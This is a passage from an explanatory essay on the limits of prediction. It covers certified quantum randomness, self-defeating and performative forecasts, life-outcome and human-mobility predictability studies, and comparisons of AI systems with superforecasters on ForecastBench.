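Bell tests have since become much faster. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a public service in Colorado that measures entangled photons at two stations 110 meters apart. Each run collects 15 million rounds in a minute and publishes 512 random bits. In the service's first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 runs succeeded, and most failures were software errors.

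Using a Bell test to produce randomness looks circular, because the test itself needs random measurement settings. The Zurich team showed that these settings can be slightly predictable. Their method works even if an adversary could guess each bit from the source of the settings with up to 50.75% accuracy, and it turned the results into 20.4 million almost perfectly random bits. Nanowerk (2026) reported that the experiment was published in *Nature* in May 2026. The method still needs some initial unpredictability, so an experiment of this kind can't refute complete superdeterminism.

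Two demonstrations from 2025 used a single quantum computer and no Bell test. In the first, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, sent random programs over the internet to a 56-qubit Quantinuum machine, which had to return a sample of each program's output in about two seconds. The researchers used supercomputers to check whether the samples tended to be the programs' likelier outputs. An ordinary computer could fake such samples only by simulating the programs, which would have taken Frontier, then among the most powerful supercomputers, about 100 seconds each. The researchers concluded that most of the good samples must have come from real quantum measurements, and certified 71,313 bits of randomness.

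This certificate depends on how much computing power the machine's owner has. Liu and colleagues assume that a simulation's accuracy rises in proportion to the computing power used. On that assumption, an owner with about 14 times Frontier's power could have passed the test without a quantum computer and known every supposedly random bit in advance. A superintelligence might need less power if it found a faster way to simulate the programs.

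Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, made cheating harder by withholding the final measurement instructions until the last moment. This left an average of 30 milliseconds for any simulation. They used Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios machine and, like the Zurich team, started from imperfect random numbers. The assumption about computing power has to hold only while the experiment runs, so a faster computer built later couldn't invalidate the certificate.

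| Demonstration | Certified output | What the certificate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Pironio and colleagues | 42 bits | Bell test |
| Kavuri and colleagues | 512 bits per run | Bell test |
| Kulikov and colleagues | 20.4 million bits | Bell test |
| Liu and colleagues, 56-qubit machine | 71,313 bits | Assumed computational hardness |
| Liu and colleagues, Helios | A 4,093-bit seed for purifying further random numbers | Assumed computational hardness |

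The advantage of the second approach is that the user doesn't need to control the hardware. *Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* (2026) points out that keeping two devices from communicating is generally impractical. But only the Bell tests give certificates that don't depend on how well the adversary can calculate.

That difference matters for keeping secrets from a superintelligence, which might find a shortcut for predicting a pseudorandom generator even if the seed were certified random. If someone instead combined each bit of a message with its own private random bit from a Bell test, and never reused those bits, every message of the same length would fit the encrypted text equally well, so even unlimited computing power couldn't pick out the right one.

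## Predictors that are part of what they predict

Some events become impossible to predict only when someone involved learns the forecast, whereas a quantum measurement is just as hard to predict if nobody hears the forecast. Suppose a forecaster has to announce the chance that Carol will come to a party on Friday, and Carol likes proving forecasters wrong. She goes if the announced chance is 50% or less and stays at home otherwise.

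Every announcement is wrong. If the forecaster says 30% or 50%, the true chance is 100%, and if they say 51% or 90%, it is zero. Knowing everything about Carol, including her rule, doesn't let the forecaster announce the right number. Their best option is to announce 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasting a fair coin gives the same score, although Carol's behavior isn't random.

### From Popper to Scriven

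In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that any machine that predicts the world is part of the world, and argued that it can't fully predict its own future. According to Takács, Popper derived this from the work of Kurt Gödel, who had proved that the usual systems of mathematics always leave some true statements unproved.

The brain scientist Donald MacKay considered what happens when people believe a forecast about themselves. Suppose a scientist scans your brain and works out that you will choose tea. If you believe this, your brain is no longer in the state the scientist scanned, so the forecast may no longer hold.

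Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that keeping a forecast secret, an obvious way around both Carol and MacKay, isn't always enough. In one of his examples, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record. The agent announces no forecast, but the driver can tell that the agent expects another crash, and may drive more carefully as a result.

Scriven then imagined a contrarian who has all the predictor's information and enough computing power to work out whatever follows from it. If the information implied that the contrarian would turn left, the contrarian would find this out and turn right. The forecast would then be false, but true information can't imply something false. Scriven concluded that the information implies no forecast of the contrarian's choice, so the predictor can't derive one from it even in secret.

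But a contrarian can't defy everyone. If one forecaster says Carol will go to the party and another says she won't, one of them must be right. Scriven noted that someone with n options can defy at most n − 1 forecasters.

### Who runs out of time first

The next year Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the contrarian can both have enough computing power at once. The predictor needs enough to make its prediction, because otherwise its failure would only show that it was too slow. The contrarian needs enough to repeat the predictor's calculation. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that both conditions could be met together.

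Suppose the predictor and the contrarian must each simulate the other's whole calculation, and that simulating a calculation takes one step more than the calculation itself. If the predictor uses 1,000 steps, the contrarian needs 1,001, and then the predictor needs 1,002, so they can't both finish, however many steps each has. If only the predictor finishes, its secret forecast comes true, but if it doesn't finish, it has to guess.

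For any given predictor, there could be a contrarian it can't predict. Scriven wanted to show that some contrarian could defeat every possible predictor, but that doesn't follow. Lewis and Richardson also considered a contrarian who can postpone the choice for as long as the calculation takes. If the predictor can also keep calculating for as long as it needs, neither would ever finish.

This matters a great deal if the predictor is a superintelligence. A person trying to defy its secret forecasts could not work them out fast enough, and would do better to choose by tossing a coin.

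### Why determinism survives

Philosophers now call this problem the *paradox of predictability*. Ismael revived it in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* by asking what would happen if Laplace's intelligence had to reveal its prediction to a machine that, like the engineer's lamp, does the opposite of any prediction it receives.

Determinism requires only that the past and the laws of nature fix what happens, and here they fix both the announcement and the lamp's response. An outside observer could predict both. The intelligence itself could announce "on" and write "off" in a sealed envelope, and this secret prediction would be correct because the lamp responds only to the announcement. The paradox returns only if the envelope's contents can also affect the lamp.

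What can't exist is a predictor that always announces the truth, connected to a lamp that always does the opposite. If an engineer connected two real machines in this way, the predictor would announce something false or never announce anything, or the lamp would malfunction. A predictor that tried to simulate the whole setup, for example, would have to simulate itself simulating the setup, and so on. (Turing's proof of undecidability uses a similar trick, with a program that does the opposite of what a supposed predictor says it will do.)

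Many philosophers conclude that determinism guarantees predictability only for an observer outside the universe. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) disagrees, arguing that the paradox has no implications for determinism or for whether deterministic systems are predictable. That seems right about determinism, but predictability depends on whether the predictor has to tell the system its prediction. Scriven himself accepted that a contrarian's behavior may follow exact laws, and that we could explain it afterward even though we couldn't have predicted it.

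### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Most people respond to forecasts, but unlike Carol, they don't do exactly the opposite. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the public's reaction in advance. The social scientist Herbert Simon showed the same for elections that year.

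Suppose drivers avoid a beach road when they expect a traffic jam. If a radio station announces a chance p of a jam on Saturday, the true chance becomes 0.8 − 0.5p. Announcing 80% would keep so many people at home that the true chance fell to 40%. But the station can look for a number that remains correct after people have heard it:

p = 0.8 − 0.5p
1.5p = 0.8
p ≈ 0.533

If it announces 53.3%, the true chance is also 53.3%. Mathematicians call this number a *fixed point*.

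A fixed point always exists if the true chance changes without jumps as the announcement changes. When the station announces 0%, the true chance can't be lower, and when it announces 100%, the true chance can't be higher, so the announcement and the true chance must be equal at some point from 0% to 100%. Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to many forecasts at once. The argument doesn't apply to Carol because her true chance jumps from 100% to 0% when the announcement reaches 50%.

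Scriven objected that elections may contain the same kind of jump, because 50% is where a forecast switches from one winner to the other. Suppose a candidate has the support of 52% of voters, but 5% of all voters are supporters who will desert her if a poll says she will win. She gets 47% if the pollster predicts a share above 50%, and 52% otherwise, so no prediction is correct. If only 1% would desert her, a prediction of 51% would come true.

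Jordan (1980) later showed, in *On the predictability of economic events*, that correct public forecasts may not exist for whole economies either. This can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

An event can also have more than one correct forecast. Suppose a newspaper announces the chance of a run on a bank. Any number below 50% leaves the true chance at 20%, while any higher number frightens depositors and raises it to 98%. Forecasts of 20% and 98% would therefore both be correct. The expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the first and 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 for the second. A forecaster that cared only about minimizing its expected score would announce 98%, making a run almost certain.

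### Learning from outcomes the forecast has changed

If the radio station doesn't know how drivers respond, it could try to learn from experience by announcing the previous month's frequency of jams. If it starts by announcing 80%, it sees jams on 40% of Saturdays, so it announces 40% the next month. The frequency then rises to 60%, and the station's later announcements are 60%, 50%, 55%, 52.5% and so on. The error halves each month, and the announcements approach 53.3%.

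In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this process for machine learning models in general. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When predictions change the data, companies usually retrain the model on the new data, which changes the data again.

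A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its own use gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. The other two numbers describe the error measure that the model is trained to minimize. β limits how fast its slope can change, and γ is its minimum curvature. For the squared error of a single announced probability, β and γ are both 2, so only ε matters. For the beach road, ε is 0.5, so the error halved each time.

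Suppose drivers responded more strongly, so that the true chance was 1 − p. Then ε would be 1, and a station that first announced 80% would alternate between 80% and 20% forever, even though a forecast of 50% would be correct. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the condition is easier to meet when part of the data doesn't respond to the model. If 40% of drivers never heard the radio, for instance, each forecast's error would be 0.6 times the previous one's.

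Someone who knew that the true chance was 1 − p could find the 50% by algebra. Finding a stable prediction is much harder for models with many adjustable numbers. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that when εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method. They also proved, without assuming that no fast method exists, that a method that learns only by retraining may need exponentially many attempts. So a correct forecast can exist but take too much computation to find.

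A stable model isn't always the most accurate one. For the beach road, the expected Brier score is 0.8 − 2.1p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 0.525. At that announcement the true chance is 0.5375, so the station gets its best score by announcing a probability slightly below the true one. When Brier proved that honesty gives the best score, he assumed that the forecast couldn't affect the rain.

### Calibrated forecasts of a contrarian

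Even Carol's forecaster can achieve a kind of accuracy by randomizing. Suppose they toss a coin every week and announce 50% on heads and 50.1% on tails. Carol goes to the party after hearing 50% and stays home after hearing 50.1%, so she goes about half the time. Anyone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest percent will find them calibrated.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that, however people respond to forecasts, a forecaster can efficiently learn to make forecasts that pass any reasonable set of checks, as long as the checks don't depend on telling nearly identical forecasts apart. The forecaster doesn't need to know beforehand how people will respond.

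But a forecaster can pass these checks and still predict poorly. In one of Perdomo's examples, the true chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the announced chance if the announcement is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise. Randomizing between announcements just around 50% gives calibrated forecasts with a Brier score of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0% is slightly miscalibrated, since it makes the true chance 1%, but it scores 0.01 because the event becomes much more predictable.

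*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extended the result to models that also change the information people give about themselves, as when loan applicants adjust their finances to suit a bank's model. Without assuming anything about how people respond, the paper proved that picking at random among a learner's past models gives a stable mixture, as long as the learner's average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

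With Carol, a forecaster who always announces last week's result will alternate between 0% and 100% forever. A forecaster who starts at 0% and then announces the average of all past results will say 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57% and so on, settling toward 50%.

Jumps like Carol's also occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo describe public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff are then much more likely to graduate than students just above it.

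### Two devices that predict each other

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) looked for limits on any predictor inside the universe it predicts. He defined an *inference device* as anything that someone can set up to address a question and that later gives a yes-or-no answer, such as a computer making a forecast, an astronomer with a telescope, or a person trying to remember something.

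Let u be a complete history of the universe, X(u) the device's setup in that history, and Y(u) its answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can *infer* a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, there is a setup for which the device correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?" in every possible history that contains that setup.

No device can infer everything. If someone asks a device "Will your answer to this question be no?", both yes and no are wrong. This is the same problem as in the lamp example, except that the device is both the predictor and the thing being predicted.

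The result about two devices takes one more step. Suppose Alice and Bob can each infer the other's answer, and that any setup of Alice can occur together with any setup of Bob. We ask Alice whether Bob will say yes, and we ask Bob whether Alice will say no. For both to be right, we need

Y(Alice) = Y(Bob) and Y(Bob) = −Y(Alice)

which is impossible. So at most one of them can infer the other's answers. Wolpert also defines a stronger ability, which is roughly to work out another device's answer for every way of setting that device up, and proves that two devices can't both have this ability with respect to each other.

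The proof doesn't use any law of physics. Wolpert (2017) points out in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that the limits would hold in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, even if its inhabitants could send signals faster than light and had computers more powerful than any Turing machine. He had earlier concluded that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense".

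The sense is very limited, because the theorem only excludes certainty about a special combination of questions. Suppose that in each round, separate coin tosses decide whether we ask Alice "Will Bob say yes?" or "Will Bob say no?", and whether we ask Bob the same about Alice. In half the rounds the questions conflict and exactly one of the two people is right, so their success rates can't add up to more than 150%. If Alice says yes every time, Bob can be right in every round while she is right in half of them.

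The theorem allows either of them to predict eclipses, or what the other will have for lunch. It also allows a superintelligence to predict all of a person's answers, provided the person can't do the same in return. For real predictors, the limits on measurement and computation will almost always matter more.

### Opponents and prices

People who compete often want to be unpredictable. In the game of *matching pennies*, Alice and Bob each secretly choose heads or tails. Alice wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. If Alice chooses heads 60% of the time and Bob notices, he can choose tails every time and win 60% of the rounds. Alice can avoid giving him an advantage only by choosing each side half the time, in an order he can't predict. The same is true of Bob.

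Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*. Bob can know Alice's strategy perfectly and still win only half the time. People who try to choose at random in their heads tend to leave patterns, which a good predictor could exploit. But even a superintelligence would win only half the time against someone who took their choices from private random bits certified by a Bell test.

Adding options makes the predictor's task harder. In Scriven's Cold War example, an attacker will bomb one of two cities. The defender has enough missiles to protect one city with a 75% chance of success, so if it has to guess which one, its overall chance is 37.5%. With five possible targets, that chance falls to 15%.

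Randomizing is a limited defense. It works in matching pennies because which choice is better depends only on what the opponent chooses. In chess most moves are bad, so a weak player who chose moves at random would lose even faster.

In financial markets, a trader profits by knowing something that other traders haven't yet acted on. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that prices can't reflect all the information that is costly to obtain. If they did, anyone could learn that information from prices for free, so nobody would pay to collect it, and prices would never come to reflect it.

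Suppose it costs $50,000 to research a company. If 10 traders do the research, each might make $80,000 by buying or selling before the price adjusts. If 20 do, their trades move the price closer to the company's true value, and each makes $50,000, just enough to cover the research. If 30 do, each makes $30,000, which doesn't cover it. So about 20 traders will do the research, and the price will stay somewhat wrong. Other traders can't fully work out what those 20 know from the price, because it also moves when people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.

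If AI cut the cost of the research to $30,000, about 30 traders would do it and the price would become more accurate. The same reasoning applies to AI forecasters trading on prediction markets. A superintelligence that could do the research for almost nothing might remove nearly all of the error, but it would have no financial reason to remove the last part, because finding it would cost more than it was worth.

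## How well individual lives and hit songs can be predicted

Most people are easier to predict than Carol because they never hear the forecast. For example, a researcher who uses a survey to predict whether a family will lose its home doesn't tell the family. Such forecasts have still been poor, and social scientists have tried several ways to find out how much they could improve.

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study that has followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organizers gave researchers 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected by the time the child was nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's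 grit, whether the family had suffered material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken job training. The researchers could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest.

The organizers scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

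An R² of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 is perfect. The best of the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. If 20% of caregivers lost a job, giving every family a 20% chance would produce a Brier score (the mean squared error for a yes-or-no outcome) of 0.16, and an R² of 0.05 would lower it only to 0.152.

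A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse than the winners. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status, all at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or a similar measure, at age nine.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Every team also tended to fail on the same families, such as those whose children had unusually high or low grades. This suggests the data lacked information the teams needed, though it could also mean that the methods of 2017 shared weaknesses.

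### Bella, Charles, Lola and Hennessey

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to 40 of the families to find out what the data lacked. They focused on grades, which run from 1 to 4, and deliberately chose many children who had done much better or worse than the best model predicted.

Some of the error came from events after age nine. Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles attended an online school, and the model predicted a grade point average of 3.15. He got 1.75 in the term used to measure his grades, when he was studying in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother made him move back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

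The survey did not capture other information that existed by age nine. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04, and she got 3.75. Hennessey answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. But they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25.

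Lundberg and colleagues count all of this as irreducible error for this task, because no better method of analysis could remove it. The rest is learning error, which comes from having too few examples. The teams knew the grades of only 2,121 children. Even 1,000 of the variables form 499,500 pairs, and the effect of one variable in a pair may depend on the other. More families would reduce the learning error but wouldn't reveal Lola's neighbor. A question about neighbors might reveal her, but it would also add another variable whose effect the model has to learn.

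The interviews don't show how much of the error came from each source. They also depend on hindsight. Once we know that Bella dropped out, her father's death looks like the reason, but other children lose a parent and keep their grades. And the events that nobody could have foreseen when the children were nine could have been foreseen closer to the time. For example, someone who checked on Charles during that term could have predicted his grades quite well.

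### Eight histories of the same songs

Bella lived only once, so nobody can check whether a child with the same start would also drop out. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran this kind of check on pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

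Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors in that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who saw no download counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost anything else could happen. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of downloads, which made the counts harder to ignore. The gap between hits and flops grew, and so did the differences between worlds.

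Suppose a song gets 1% of the downloads in one world, 5% in another and 9% in a third. A forecaster who knows everything about the song, and about the tastes of teenagers in general, has no reason to make a different forecast for each world. The best single forecast is 5%, which is off by 4 percentage points in two of the three worlds, and no further study of the song would help. An ordinary market has only one world, so a forecaster who predicts 5% and sees 9% can't tell whether they misjudged the song or the song was lucky.

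Any two groups will differ a little even if nobody influences anybody. To allow for this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts split the visitors who saw no counts into two random halves, repeated this 1,000 times, and measured how much each song's share differed between the halves. The shares differed more between the eight worlds than between the halves, so people following one another caused much of the unpredictability.

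The researchers concluded that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability. That is right about songs but too strong about participants. Different people visited each world, in a different order. An ideal predictor that knew every visitor's tastes and order of arrival might be able to predict the downloads one at a time, unless chaos in the visitors' brains prevented it. The experiment shows that forecasts based on the songs and the public's general taste have limited accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the outcome was strictly a matter of chance. A forecaster could also do better by waiting for the first few hundred downloads.

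Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with a very different group of participants and got similar results. In another follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), false information about which songs were popular weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success. So it is easier for whoever controls the charts to influence which songs become hits than to predict them.

### From entropy to a 93% ceiling

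*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) estimated how well anyone could predict where people go. Nobody can rerun a person's week, so the researchers used the many similar weeks in a long record. They had three months of phone company records for 45,000 people. For each call, the records gave the nearest mobile phone tower, which covered about 3 square kilometers on average.

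First they estimated the entropy of each person's next hourly location, given the earlier ones. The usual method, which Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, measures how much a record repeats itself. For each hour, it finds the shortest run of locations starting there that has not occurred before. If the record has n entries and these runs have an average length of Λ, the entropy is roughly

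S ≈ (log₂ n) / Λ

Three months contain about 2,160 hours, and log₂ 2,160 ≈ 11.1. If a run of hourly locations has to be 14 hours long, on average, before it differs from every earlier run, the entropy is 11.1/14 ≈ 0.8 bits per hour. Song and colleagues found this typical value, but for most people they had no location for about 70% of the hours and had to extrapolate to a complete record. Someone who moved at random among 64 places every hour would have an entropy of 6 bits per hour.

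The second step uses *Fano's inequality*, which converts entropy into a maximum accuracy. If a person moves among N places and the best possible predictor is right a fraction Π of the time, then

S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). The two terms stand for two pieces of missing information. With Π = 0.93 and N = 64, finding out whether the guess is right takes H(0.93) ≈ 0.37 bits. If it is wrong, the person could be in any of 63 other places. Finding out which takes at most log₂ 63 ≈ 5.98 bits, but this is necessary only 7% of the time, so it adds 0.42 bits. The total is about 0.8 bits, which matches the typical person. If a predictor could be right 97% of the time, the same sum would allow at most 0.37 bits, so a person with 0.8 bits can't be that predictable.

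Song and colleagues calculated this ceiling for each person and found that it was nearly always close to 93%, even for people who regularly traveled hundreds of kilometers. No method in the study reached it. Simply guessing the person's most frequent location for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time.

### Why the ceiling moves

The 93% figure depends heavily on the question asked. Suppose a person changes place three times a day. If we ask every 15 minutes where they will be 15 minutes later, the answer "the same place" is right 93 times out of 96, or 97% of the time. If we ask every hour where they will be an hour later, it is right 21 times out of 24, or 88%. If we ask only where they will go when they next move, that answer is always wrong.

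*Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) used phone locations from 454 students in Denmark to show that the predictability of people's movements depends on what is being predicted. For predicting which 50-meter square a student would be in over the next 15 minutes, the upper limit on accuracy was about 95%. A model that used the student's current square was right about 70% of the time, but so was a rule that always predicted the student would stay put. For predicting the next place a student would visit, the limit fell to 68% and the model's accuracy to about 40%. Between 20% and 25% of moves were to places the student had never been before, which a model that chooses from the student's past locations can't predict.

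Location is easier to predict when the areas are larger. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which merging small map squares into larger ones raised the ceiling on accuracy from about 90% to 93%. If one square covered all of Denmark, a predictor could be right almost every time without knowing anything about the student's day.

This also makes it hard to say whether a model has reached its ceiling. Lu, Wetter and colleagues, in *Approaching the Limit of Predictability in Human Mobility*, calculated a ceiling of 88% for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire and found that simple models were right 87% of the time for one type of trajectory and 95% for another. But according to Cuttone and colleagues, the models only had to predict the county-sized area where a person would end the day, which for most people is where they live.

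Neural networks have since clearly beaten some of these ceilings. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility*, tested several on three sets of detailed location records:

| Where most of the records came from | Calculated ceiling | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 50% | 76% |
| Lake Geneva region | 65% | 78% |
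| Beijing | 43% | 70% |

Fano's inequality is a theorem, so no predictor can beat a ceiling based on the correct entropy. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the entropy estimates were too high. The estimation method looks for runs of locations that repeat exactly, and most of the runs it finds in practice are very short. If someone visits their mother on the first Sunday of every month but does different things in between, the method will mostly miss the pattern, while a neural network with a long memory can learn it.

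Even a correct entropy value limits accuracy only for predictors that have no information except where the person has been. Song and colleagues point out that our movements look random to someone who doesn't know our motives and schedule. A predictor with access to a person's calendar could often predict a trip to a new city weeks ahead.

### Models trained on life records

Researchers have recently applied the methods behind language models to whole lives. A system called life2vec treats each event in a person's life, such as a new job or a diagnosis, as a word. Its creators trained it on Danish records covering about six million people and used it to predict, among other things, who would die early. *ASCENDgpt* (2025), a paper about a model of heart disease risk, reports that life2vec scored 0.41 on that task, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

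Few countries have records like Denmark's, so Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) started from a language model already trained on ordinary text. For *LifeSentence*, they wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey as lists of events and trained the model to continue them. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) took a similar approach to predicting who would move house.

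LifeSentence correctly predicted the type of the next event in a person's life 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best of five older methods. It got both the type and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. Some events are easy to predict. For example, the next event after the start of military service is almost always its end. Death is much harder to predict. When it was the next event, LifeSentence predicted it 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the best older method.

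The older methods had all scored between 9% and 15% at predicting type and age together. LifeSentence more than doubled the best of those scores using the same people's histories. So when many methods get similar scores, as they did in the Fragile Families Challenge, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the data allow nothing better.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A Dutch competition called PreFer gives the best evidence so far about how close such models are to a limit. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. The organizers asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data from 2020 and earlier. One version of the task provided detailed survey data on 987 people to learn from, and the other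 provided data on about four million people from government records covering the whole population.

The organizers scored the predictions with F1, which combines the percentage of new parents the model identified with the percentage of people it identified who had a child. A perfect score is 1. The best model using government records identified 64% of the new parents, but only 55% of the people it identified had a child, so its F1 was 0.59.

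| Method | Government records | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Whether and when people said they intended to have a child | Not available | 0.64 |
| Model based on life2vec | 0.57 | Not entered |
| Language model trained on life histories | 0.57 | Not entered |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

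Both winners used decision trees, a well-established method, and the newer models trained on life histories did slightly worse. Data on more people wouldn't have helped much, since accuracy barely improved after the first 100,000. The scores in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because a larger share of the people in the survey had children, which makes a high F1 easier to get. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both winners on the same people, the survey model still made smaller errors. Much of its advantage came from asking people about their plans, which no government record contains.

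The ceiling in the last row comes from a simulation of human reproduction by Sivak and colleagues, in which people's age, partner and plans were fully known and never changed. Couples who wanted a child had some chance of conceiving each month and some chance of losing the pregnancy, and some of the others had a child because contraception failed. A model given everything except these chance outcomes scored between 0.86 and 0.96, depending mainly on how many births result from failed contraception.

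The true limit could be above or below that range. The simulation leaves out that people change their minds, separate and meet new partners, and including this would lower the limit. But some of what it treats as chance, such as how easily a particular woman conceives, might be partly predictable from medical or genetic data, and better measurements would then raise the limit.

AI models have improved a great deal since the 2024 PreFer entries, so a current model might find patterns in the government records that every team missed, as LifeSentence did in the German survey. But it couldn't tell from tax and housing records that a couple had decided last week to try for a baby. A superintelligence that could talk to the couple would have a much bigger advantage than one that could only analyze their records, though it would have to ask again when their plans changed.

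The total number of new parents is far easier to predict. About 15% of the 5.9 million people in the records, or roughly 880,000, had a child in those three years. If each person's chance were known and couples decided independently, luck would typically change that total by only about a thousand, or 0.1%. A recession or a new housing policy could change the total by much more, because either would affect many couples at once.

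## AI and human forecasters of world events

Sivak and colleagues could estimate a limit on how accurately births can be predicted because researchers know roughly how likely a couple is to conceive each month. Nobody can simulate elections and wars that way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nevertheless predicted that people are already close to the limit in forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at this task.

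Narayanan and Kapoor contrast forecasting with chess, where computers win largely because people calculate so slowly. Someone forecasting an election has weeks to think, so speed matters much less. They believe that most of the error left in such forecasts is irreducible and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They mean the performance of trained people, preferably working in teams and with simple automated tools. They are unsure how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor calibration.

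### Catching up with the superforecasters

The best-known test is ForecastBench. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no AI can have learned the answers in training. Software generates half of the questions, such as those about share prices, from databases. The other half, the *market questions*, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The benchmark compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

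In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For each system, the institute calculated a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All of these are above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no named AI system had done before.

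The superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions in July 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for how hard each set was, and it says the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the 2024 forecasts did not fairly represent human ability. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news comes in. In randomized trials, teams did better than individuals. Good Judgment also complains that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are nothing like the unprecedented situations its clients ask about.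 In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had already said that most of its clients need probabilities for several possible outcomes or for a range of numbers. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but its complaints are reasonable.

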